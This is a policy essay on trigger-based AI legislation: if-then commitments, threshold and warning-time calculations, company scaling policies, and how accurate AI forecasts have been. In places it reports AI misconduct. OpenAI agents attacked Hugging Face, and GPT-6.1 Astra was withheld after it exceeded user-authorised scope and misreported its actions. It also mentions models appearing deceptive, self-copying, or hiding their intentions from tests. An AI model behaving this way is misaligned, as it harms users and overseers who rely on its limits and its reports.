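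Rules against rare catastrophes are the hardest to review. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 5% a year without a testing rule and half that with one. The chance of getting through three years without a disaster would be about 86% without the rule and 93% with it. Three uneventful years are likely in both cases, so Congress could learn almost nothing from them about whether the rule worked, and opponents could easily present them as proof that the danger never existed. Reviewers would learn much more from test results, near misses and incident reports. They will have three years of those in 2030 only if the government starts collecting them in 2027.

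## Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can tie a rule to an event, which avoids the guess about timing that a sunset clause requires. A trigger-based rule might apply only once a model reaches a certain ability or AI causes a certain effect.

Rules that wait for a trigger have attracted people who agree on little else. A legislator who expects a model next year that can help an amateur build a biological weapon has an obvious reason to vote for a rule about such models. One who believes AI will never do this can also vote for it, because they would expect the rule never to burden anyone much.

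### From company pledges to laws with branches

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained the approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing or developing the model until they are. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. He had helped to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since published policies of this kind. Later that year, his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

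Karnofsky argued that people can support if-then commitments without agreeing on whether major dangers are close. People who expect a dangerous capability soon will also expect the safeguards soon, while people who expect it much later, or never, will expect companies to run some tests and otherwise carry on as before.

This compromise settles disagreements about timing, but people may also disagree about the response. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a model gives expert advice on pathogens and still prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA to restricting the model. Karnofsky concedes that tight enough control of materials might make biological weapons infeasible even for people with expert help.

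The law professor Martin Skladany wants legislatures to adopt the same structure. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* borrows the decision tree from machine learning, where each answer leads to a different branch. If job losses mounted, one set of laws would take effect, with extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If employment grew, another set would bring better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies. Some provisions would be sliding scales, so that taxes on the wealthy rose automatically as incomes became less equal. Skladany thinks companies would also benefit, because they would know in advance how the law would change in response to their actions.

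Skladany finds the companies' own if-then commitments insufficient because they do not cover every laboratory, carry no penalties and leave a public question to private judgement. A law would fix all three problems within one country. But the employment branches show how easily a trigger-based law can lose its appeal as a compromise, because the more likely the trigger seems, the more the vote becomes an ordinary argument about the policy. A legislator who opposes a universal wage might accept it as a remote possibility, but would be unlikely to accept it after reading forecasts of mass unemployment.

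### The parts of a trigger

A rule that waits for a trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a response, somebody who decides whether the model or the economy has crossed the threshold, and a lead time before the response takes effect. A mistake in any of these can make the rule useless.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that advises somebody on making a chemical or biological weapon. The indicator is the quality of the advice. The threshold is a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%, for a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

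Measuring this directly would require people to make and release the weapon, so evaluators use substitutes. They can ask novices to do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat to find out which steps need the most help. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, so these questions can give good evidence that a model is safe. They give only weak evidence that it is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work.

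The response in Karnofsky's example requires the developer to release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. Anyone writing such a response needs to know that these safeguards are possible. In 2024, nobody could make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything else, so the commitment might have amounted to a ban.

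The person who decides whether a trigger has been met may be a company's chief executive, an outside evaluator or a government official. That person will often have inconclusive evidence, so a good trigger also has to specify what happens in that case. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest that a model is fairly close to the tripwire. The size of the buffer depends on the lead time.

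### What to measure

Most proposals use one of three kinds of indicator.

| Indicator | Example | When officials can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power or money spent on training | Before training starts | Better methods can produce the same ability with less |
| Tested abilities | Whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon | Once the model exists | A poor result may only mean that the test was poor |
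| Observed effects | Unemployment, or reports of accidents and attacks | After the effect has begun | Too late to prevent a sudden catastrophe |

Inputs are the easiest indicator to write into law, though they are only loosely related to harm. Developers know in advance how much computing power they will use, and an official can check the amount without understanding what the model does.

Tests of ability measure something closer to the danger, but they can miss abilities, as licensing tests can. They can also overrate a model that has memorised similar problems. Testers can reduce both errors by spending more time and hiring people skilled at getting the best performance out of a model.

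Triggers based on observed effects are the easiest for the public to accept, because they require no prediction. The United States already uses one for unemployment benefits, which can be extended by up to 13 weeks when a state's insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same period in the two previous years. Officials do not have to establish why people lost their jobs. A tax on AI companies that depended on job losses would be harder to run, because someone would have to determine how many of those losses AI had caused.

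Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes, and that governments may do better to notice and react when harm builds up through many small incidents. Skladany's employment laws follow the second approach, since a month of rising unemployment does damage but leaves time to respond, while an engineered pandemic would leave very little time.

Near misses are a useful middle case because they are visible and come before the worst harm. Seetharaman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A law could require such a pause, but only if companies have to report their near misses.

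### How much warning a threshold gives

A simple calculation shows where a threshold has to be. Suppose an indicator doubles at a steady rate, and that harm becomes possible when it reaches a known danger level. The warning time is the period between crossing the threshold and reaching the danger level:

warning time = doubling time × log2(danger level ÷ threshold)

The logarithm counts how many times the indicator must double to get from the threshold to the danger level. If the threshold is a quarter of the danger level, it must double twice. The warning then lasts 8 months if the indicator doubles every 4 months, and 14 months if it doubles every 7. Researchers have measured both rates for the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

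The same formula gives the threshold for a known lead time. A regulator that needs 18 months of lead time, the delay in the SAFE AI Act, has to set the threshold at about one twenty-third of the danger level if the indicator doubles every 4 months, or about one sixth if it doubles every 7 months.

| Lead time | Highest safe threshold, 4-month doubling | Highest safe threshold, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
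| 3 months | 59% of the danger level | 74% |
| 8 months | 25% | 45% |
| 14 months | 9% | 25% |
| 18 months | 4% | 17% |

A threshold at 4% of the danger level would apply to many harmless models, and their developers would have good reason to complain. This supports the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend, because a prepared government that needed only 3 months to respond could leave developers alone until their models were more than halfway to the danger level. A legislature could also set two thresholds, a low one that requires the government and developers to prepare and a higher one that restricts the models.

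The gap between tests uses up some of the warning time. If evaluators test every 6 months, a model may cross the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, which in the worst case cuts an 8-month warning to 2 months. Anthropic's first safety policy had a buffer of this kind. The company meant its tests to raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective computing power (which also counts better methods), and it repeated the tests whenever that power had grown by a factor of four. A model just below the alarm at one test could therefore be within a factor of 1.5 of the dangerous level by the next. If effective computing power doubled every 4 months, that would leave a little over 2 months.

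In 2024 Anthropic dropped the factor of six that had set the size of its buffer. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. The company had also found that one set of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer.

The formula also depends on steady growth and a known danger level, and regulators may have neither. Developers release models one at a time, so abilities rise in steps. If the danger level had been a FrontierMath score of 20% and the threshold 5%, OpenAI's o3 would have passed both at once, with no warning.

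Overestimating the danger level shortens the warning, and a large enough overestimate eliminates it. If the true level is half of what the regulator assumed, the warning is one doubling shorter, so 8 months becomes 4 and 14 becomes 7. If the true level is a quarter of the estimate, a threshold set at a quarter of the estimate gives no warning. For many abilities, nobody has an estimate. Researchers do not know, for instance, what score on a biology test corresponds to a real chance of making a weapon.

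Governments could make growth in AI abilities more predictable by limiting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one of these principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If regulators could enforce a limit on how fast abilities grow, they would no longer have to forecast the doubling time. But they would have to restrict developers before any model had crossed a threshold for danger.

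### How thresholds in law have aged

Only a few models exceeded the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold was meant for a few exceptional models, but it now covers many that are well behind the best.

The Act partly addresses this. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below it if the model's abilities justify that. The threshold is therefore a first filter that officials can correct, though they still have to notice the models below it that should be designated.

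The $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have been harder to correct, and the bill covered new models only if they had also used more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's reported training cost was about one seventeenth of $100 million, and its training run was probably below the EU's compute threshold too. The reported cost leaves out salaries, equipment and earlier experiments, so it understates what the company spent. But SB 1047 also counted only the cost of training, and even several times the reported cost would have been well under $100 million.

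Even a well-chosen cost threshold may catch the first developer to reach a given ability and miss those that follow, because the cost of reaching it falls over time. That may be enough if a government only wants early information about what AI can do, since the first model provides it, but not if it wants to prevent misuse, because people can use the later, cheaper models.

The state laws enacted since then use thresholds more modestly. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its law to follow California's approach closely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that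 mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Developers that cross these thresholds mostly have to publish documents. A badly placed threshold does less harm than it would under a licensing law, because a harmless model above it only creates paperwork. But a dangerous model below the threshold can still go unnoticed, and a revenue test makes this more likely when the developer is small.

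The laws also leave the more difficult thresholds to the companies, which have to explain in their safety frameworks how they will recognise and manage catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The new document depends on the computing thresholds in those laws, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not. Governments thus use computing power to decide which developers need a plan, and the developers use tests of their models' abilities to decide when the plan applies. Whether this protects anyone depends on how well the companies' triggers work.

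### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first of these company frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind.

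The policy changed what the company built. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers about weapons to meet the policy's third level, which it activated for relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The safeguards were affordable, so this success does not show what a company would do if a response were very expensive.

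Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were easier than the real task, so passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the safeguards as a precaution despite the uncertainty.

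Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concluded that it was too uncertain to make a strong case to outsiders. Trigger-based laws face the same serious problem, because a regulator would have to rely on the same tests and might have to defend its conclusion in court.

The threshold for automating AI research caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced that threshold with a new one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The old threshold may have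 been a poor measure of danger, but the company dropped it just as its models were getting close to it.

Version 3.0 also ended the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy still commits the company to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither condition covers a close race in which a leading competitor cannot make that argument.

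Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to stop. The old policy had an escape clause, which in 2023 applied only in an extreme emergency. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had recommended escape clauses in 2024 for commitments that companies make early and voluntarily.

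Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably have broken. Their view of the company's choice is reasonable, but it implies that outsiders had been relying on a weaker promise than many of them thought. OpenAI had already made a similar reservation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

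On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a developer can pause without a trigger, and investors may not punish it. But a pause on release is easier than the pause on training that the 2023 policy implied, because the company can keep building. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it chooses, because the pause is voluntary.

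### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, written in 2023, rated dangerous abilities from low to critical. Under it, the company would not continue developing a model that still rated critical after safeguards. In August 2026 the company reported that it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack skill in a coming model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

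In this case OpenAI was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold and acted as if it had. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk, so doubt would count against acting. The same test results could therefore trigger a response under one rule but not the other, even if both rules named the same ability.

OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first the company had designated as critical for cyberattacks, and that a limited set of organisations got access before the public. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The threshold led to a delay and stronger protection, but not a lasting halt. OpenAI had written it for a distant possibility, and by the time a model reached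 it, the company considered its 2023 framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The next decision was stricter. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the decision to concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and the other whether it accurately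 reported what it had done.

The tests measured how the model tended to behave, whereas early if-then commitments mostly concerned what a model was able to do. The tests also allowed a comparison with the previous model. A rule that no model may behave worse than its predecessor would have the considerable advantage of not requiring anyone to know the danger level. But it would approve a bad model that followed an equally bad one, and it would not specify how much bad behaviour is too much as models become more capable.

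Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The case supports both points. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own tests, so companies do not always put commercial interests first. However, outsiders mostly hear about the models a company holds back, and they cannot tell how many others came close to failing and went on sale. An outside body with access to every test result could find out.

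OpenAI has called for some decisions to move beyond individual companies. It committed in a policy statement to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Until governments agree on these approaches, each developer will continue to choose its own thresholds and judge its own models.

### What a trigger assumes about foresight

Legislators can write a trigger-based rule without knowing whether a dangerous model will arrive in 2027, in 2040 or never, which removes the argument that has most often held up AI legislation. But they have to know what to measure, and even a company that knows the technology as well as anybody can leave out an ability that soon proves important. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without ever making them a formal category, and version 3.0 of its policy dropped the earlier references to them. Five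 months later an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face in the year's best-known incident, and the month after that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its cyber skills.

Karnofsky points out that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security around a model's files, so a trigger designed for the wrong threat may still lead to useful precautions. This overlap helps with theft and misuse, but less with dangers from the developer's own use of a model.

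The measure also has to change early enough for the response to take effect before the harm it is meant to prevent. Unemployment figures can do this for a benefit scheme, because the scheme aims to limit harm that has already begun. Tests of weapons-related abilities may do it if evaluators find an ability before a malicious person does. Nobody yet knows whether any test would reliably warn of a model that hides its intentions.

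Once a trigger is met, somebody must act on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong essay, describes triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that AI models have since done or nearly done all of these things without causing a pause, and that companies should now stop as if they had promised to. Some of those signs may be less dangerous than they sounded. Anthropic reached that conclusion in 2024 about its early threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. But a developer whose model has just crossed a threshold will be tempted to decide that the threshold was too low. A legislature can make this harder by giving the decision to an agency that does not sell the model, and by requiring that a threshold be treated as crossed when there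 is doubt.

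## How well AI progress has been forecast

A trigger gives useful warning only if somebody can roughly forecast how fast its indicator will rise. Every position described so far starts from the claim that nobody can forecast AI. That claim can be partly tested, because people have made dated predictions for years and many of the dates have passed. Most forecasters expected new abilities to arrive later than they did, and extending the recent trend gave better predictions than most people's judgement. Nobody has found a way to check the forecasts of catastrophe.

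### Predictions that have come due

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with his own expectations and those of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
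| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

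Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd thinks that allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised within six would have worked well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of the most prominent public predictions, reports worse results. Of the five predictions that had come due by September 2026, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included predictions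 that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The two scorecards are compatible. The ledger collects bold claims by famous people and counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Todd mainly measured how far off the typical answers of large groups were. But he had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he mostly scored questions he had answered himself, so an independent test is useful.

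The 2022 tournament that produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk also included short-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average chances they had given to the scores that AI went on to reach on three language-model tests. Specialists gave 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3% for competition mathematics, 25% and 7.2% for general knowledge, and 43.5% and 20.1% for reading long texts. For an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, specialists gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

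Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. Somebody who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect 6% and then 8%, but steady doubling would give 8% and then 16%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

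### Extending the trend in task length

METR, the non-profit organisation that helped to develop if-then commitments, publishes the best-known trend in AI. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as:

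chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). If β were 0.8, an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 53 minutes.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better on some kinds of work than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people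 who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster.

According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR concluded at the time that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table below projects the horizon for later models at that rate and at a doubling every four months, which is close to the faster pace since 2024. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the working week reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), taken as 40 hours.

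| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Predicted, 7-month doubling | Predicted, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 5.5 hours | 22 hours |

The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since 2025, but the seven-month line was too low by a factor of about seven after 19 months. The four-month line stayed within a factor of two, or one doubling, so it was never off by more than about four months.

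*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of spending on computing power. Faisal reports the same doubling time for November 2026, so the slowdown had not come by then.

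Others expected too much progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that the time horizon could reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over 2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours within the next six months.

Critics have tested how much METR's results depend on its choices. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But at 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. A regulator who wants to know when models will reach some level can therefore tolerate a large error in the horizon, provided the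 growth rate is right. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found a smaller effect from one of its own choices. Capping task lengths at 8 hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

Another criticism is that doublings of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on some of the earlier growth, but not on the growth from 50 minutes to a working week.

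The measure has also been running out of tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Dates for human-level AI

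The dates forecast for human-level AI have not arrived yet, but they have changed a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports three surveys of AI researchers. The date they forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Formal models of AI progress have produced medians from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

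The dates also depend on how the question is framed. Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 named the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half estimated its chance of arriving by particular years, and their answers put it 34 years away.

Forecasters still disagree widely. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in September saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *METR Time Horizons* put the median date for human-level AI three years away. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that people who extend benchmark trends greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan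 and Kapoor, 2025) also rejects forecasts of sudden transformation, but explains that "normal" does not mean predictable.

Both camps can agree that METR's line is rising, but they disagree about whether success on tasks with clear answers carries over to the rest of human work. Their dispute about dates is therefore largely about which abilities will come next.

### Which abilities came first

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among the few who had expected this, and cognitive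 scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and discovering something new.

The researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Proving a theorem is harder for people, but a computer can often check a proof automatically, and developers can use the result to train the next model. This works much less well for writing novels or choosing research directions, where success is hard to define and slow to appear.

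METR's November update supports this explanation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

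Using data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 equals a delay of about 18 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply. That would make the delay longer every month, so forecasters could not correct for it by adding a constant 18 months.

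Forecasters still cannot list the next model's abilities, but a useful rule of thumb is that AI tends to improve soonest at work a computer can check. Hacking is an example, because an attack on a test system either works or fails, and cyber skills led OpenAI to slow the release of Astra. A computer cannot check a plan for a biological attack in the same way, because the laboratory work takes months and no program can score it. This offers only a little reassurance about the timing of biological threats, because a model could gain the necessary skill through better general knowledge.

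### Harm that nobody can score

Forecasts of test scores can be checked within a year or two, but a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 may not be resolved until then, and nobody could score it if it came true. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will be only weak evidence about whose odds were correct. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave that outcome a 99.62% chance, and AI experts gave it 97%. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the correct odds would be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters after seeing it.

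Researchers can survey more people, but the answers depend on how the question is asked. In their 2023 survey of researchers, Grace and colleagues used four versions of a question, all in effect about outcomes as bad as human extinction.

| What the question asked about | Gave at least a 10% chance | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of human-level AI being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 38% | 2,704 |
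| Future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 47% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 51% | 661 |
| Future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years | 41% | 655 |

People on both sides of the debate can therefore quote the survey accurately. The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is true only of the third wording. Even that majority is uncertain, because with 661 answers the margin of error is about four percentage points. The median answer was 5% or 10% in every version.

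The third result is also odd. Extinction from losing control of AI is only one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two, yet more people gave it at least a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues asked everybody about the long-run effect of human-level AI but gave each person only one of the other three questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine.

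Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, although checks for response bias found nothing that would change the results much. Members of the public who were asked similar questions were far less consistent. In one experiment, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some rare events.

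Prominent researchers still give numerical estimates of AI risk. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Nanda's deep knowledge of how models work is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but there is no record of how often his 10% forecasts of this kind come true.

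Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked, and the best-known one failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. AI became good at reading scans, but hospitals still needed radiologists. The harm from an ability depends on what employers, patients, criminals and governments do with it, so a forecaster who predicts the ability correctly can still be wrong about the harm.

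### Bias and noise

Forecasters can be wrong in two ways. Their errors may scatter at random, which statisticians call noise, or lean in one direction, which is bias. The average squared error is the sum of the two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Most forecasts of AI scores have been too low, so an official can improve on them by assuming that each score will be reached earlier than the experts think. Suppose forecasters underestimate test scores by 30 points on average, and their errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10. Their typical error is √(30² + 10²), or about 32 points. Adding 30 points to each forecast would reduce the typical error to 10. No such correction would help if the errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 32.

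Correcting forecasts for past errors is difficult. Stephanie Chan, an AI researcher, wrote in a comment on the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. *Pacing the Frontier* says it is hard to predict how much automated research will accelerate AI. If the acceleration is large, a correction based on past errors would again be too small.

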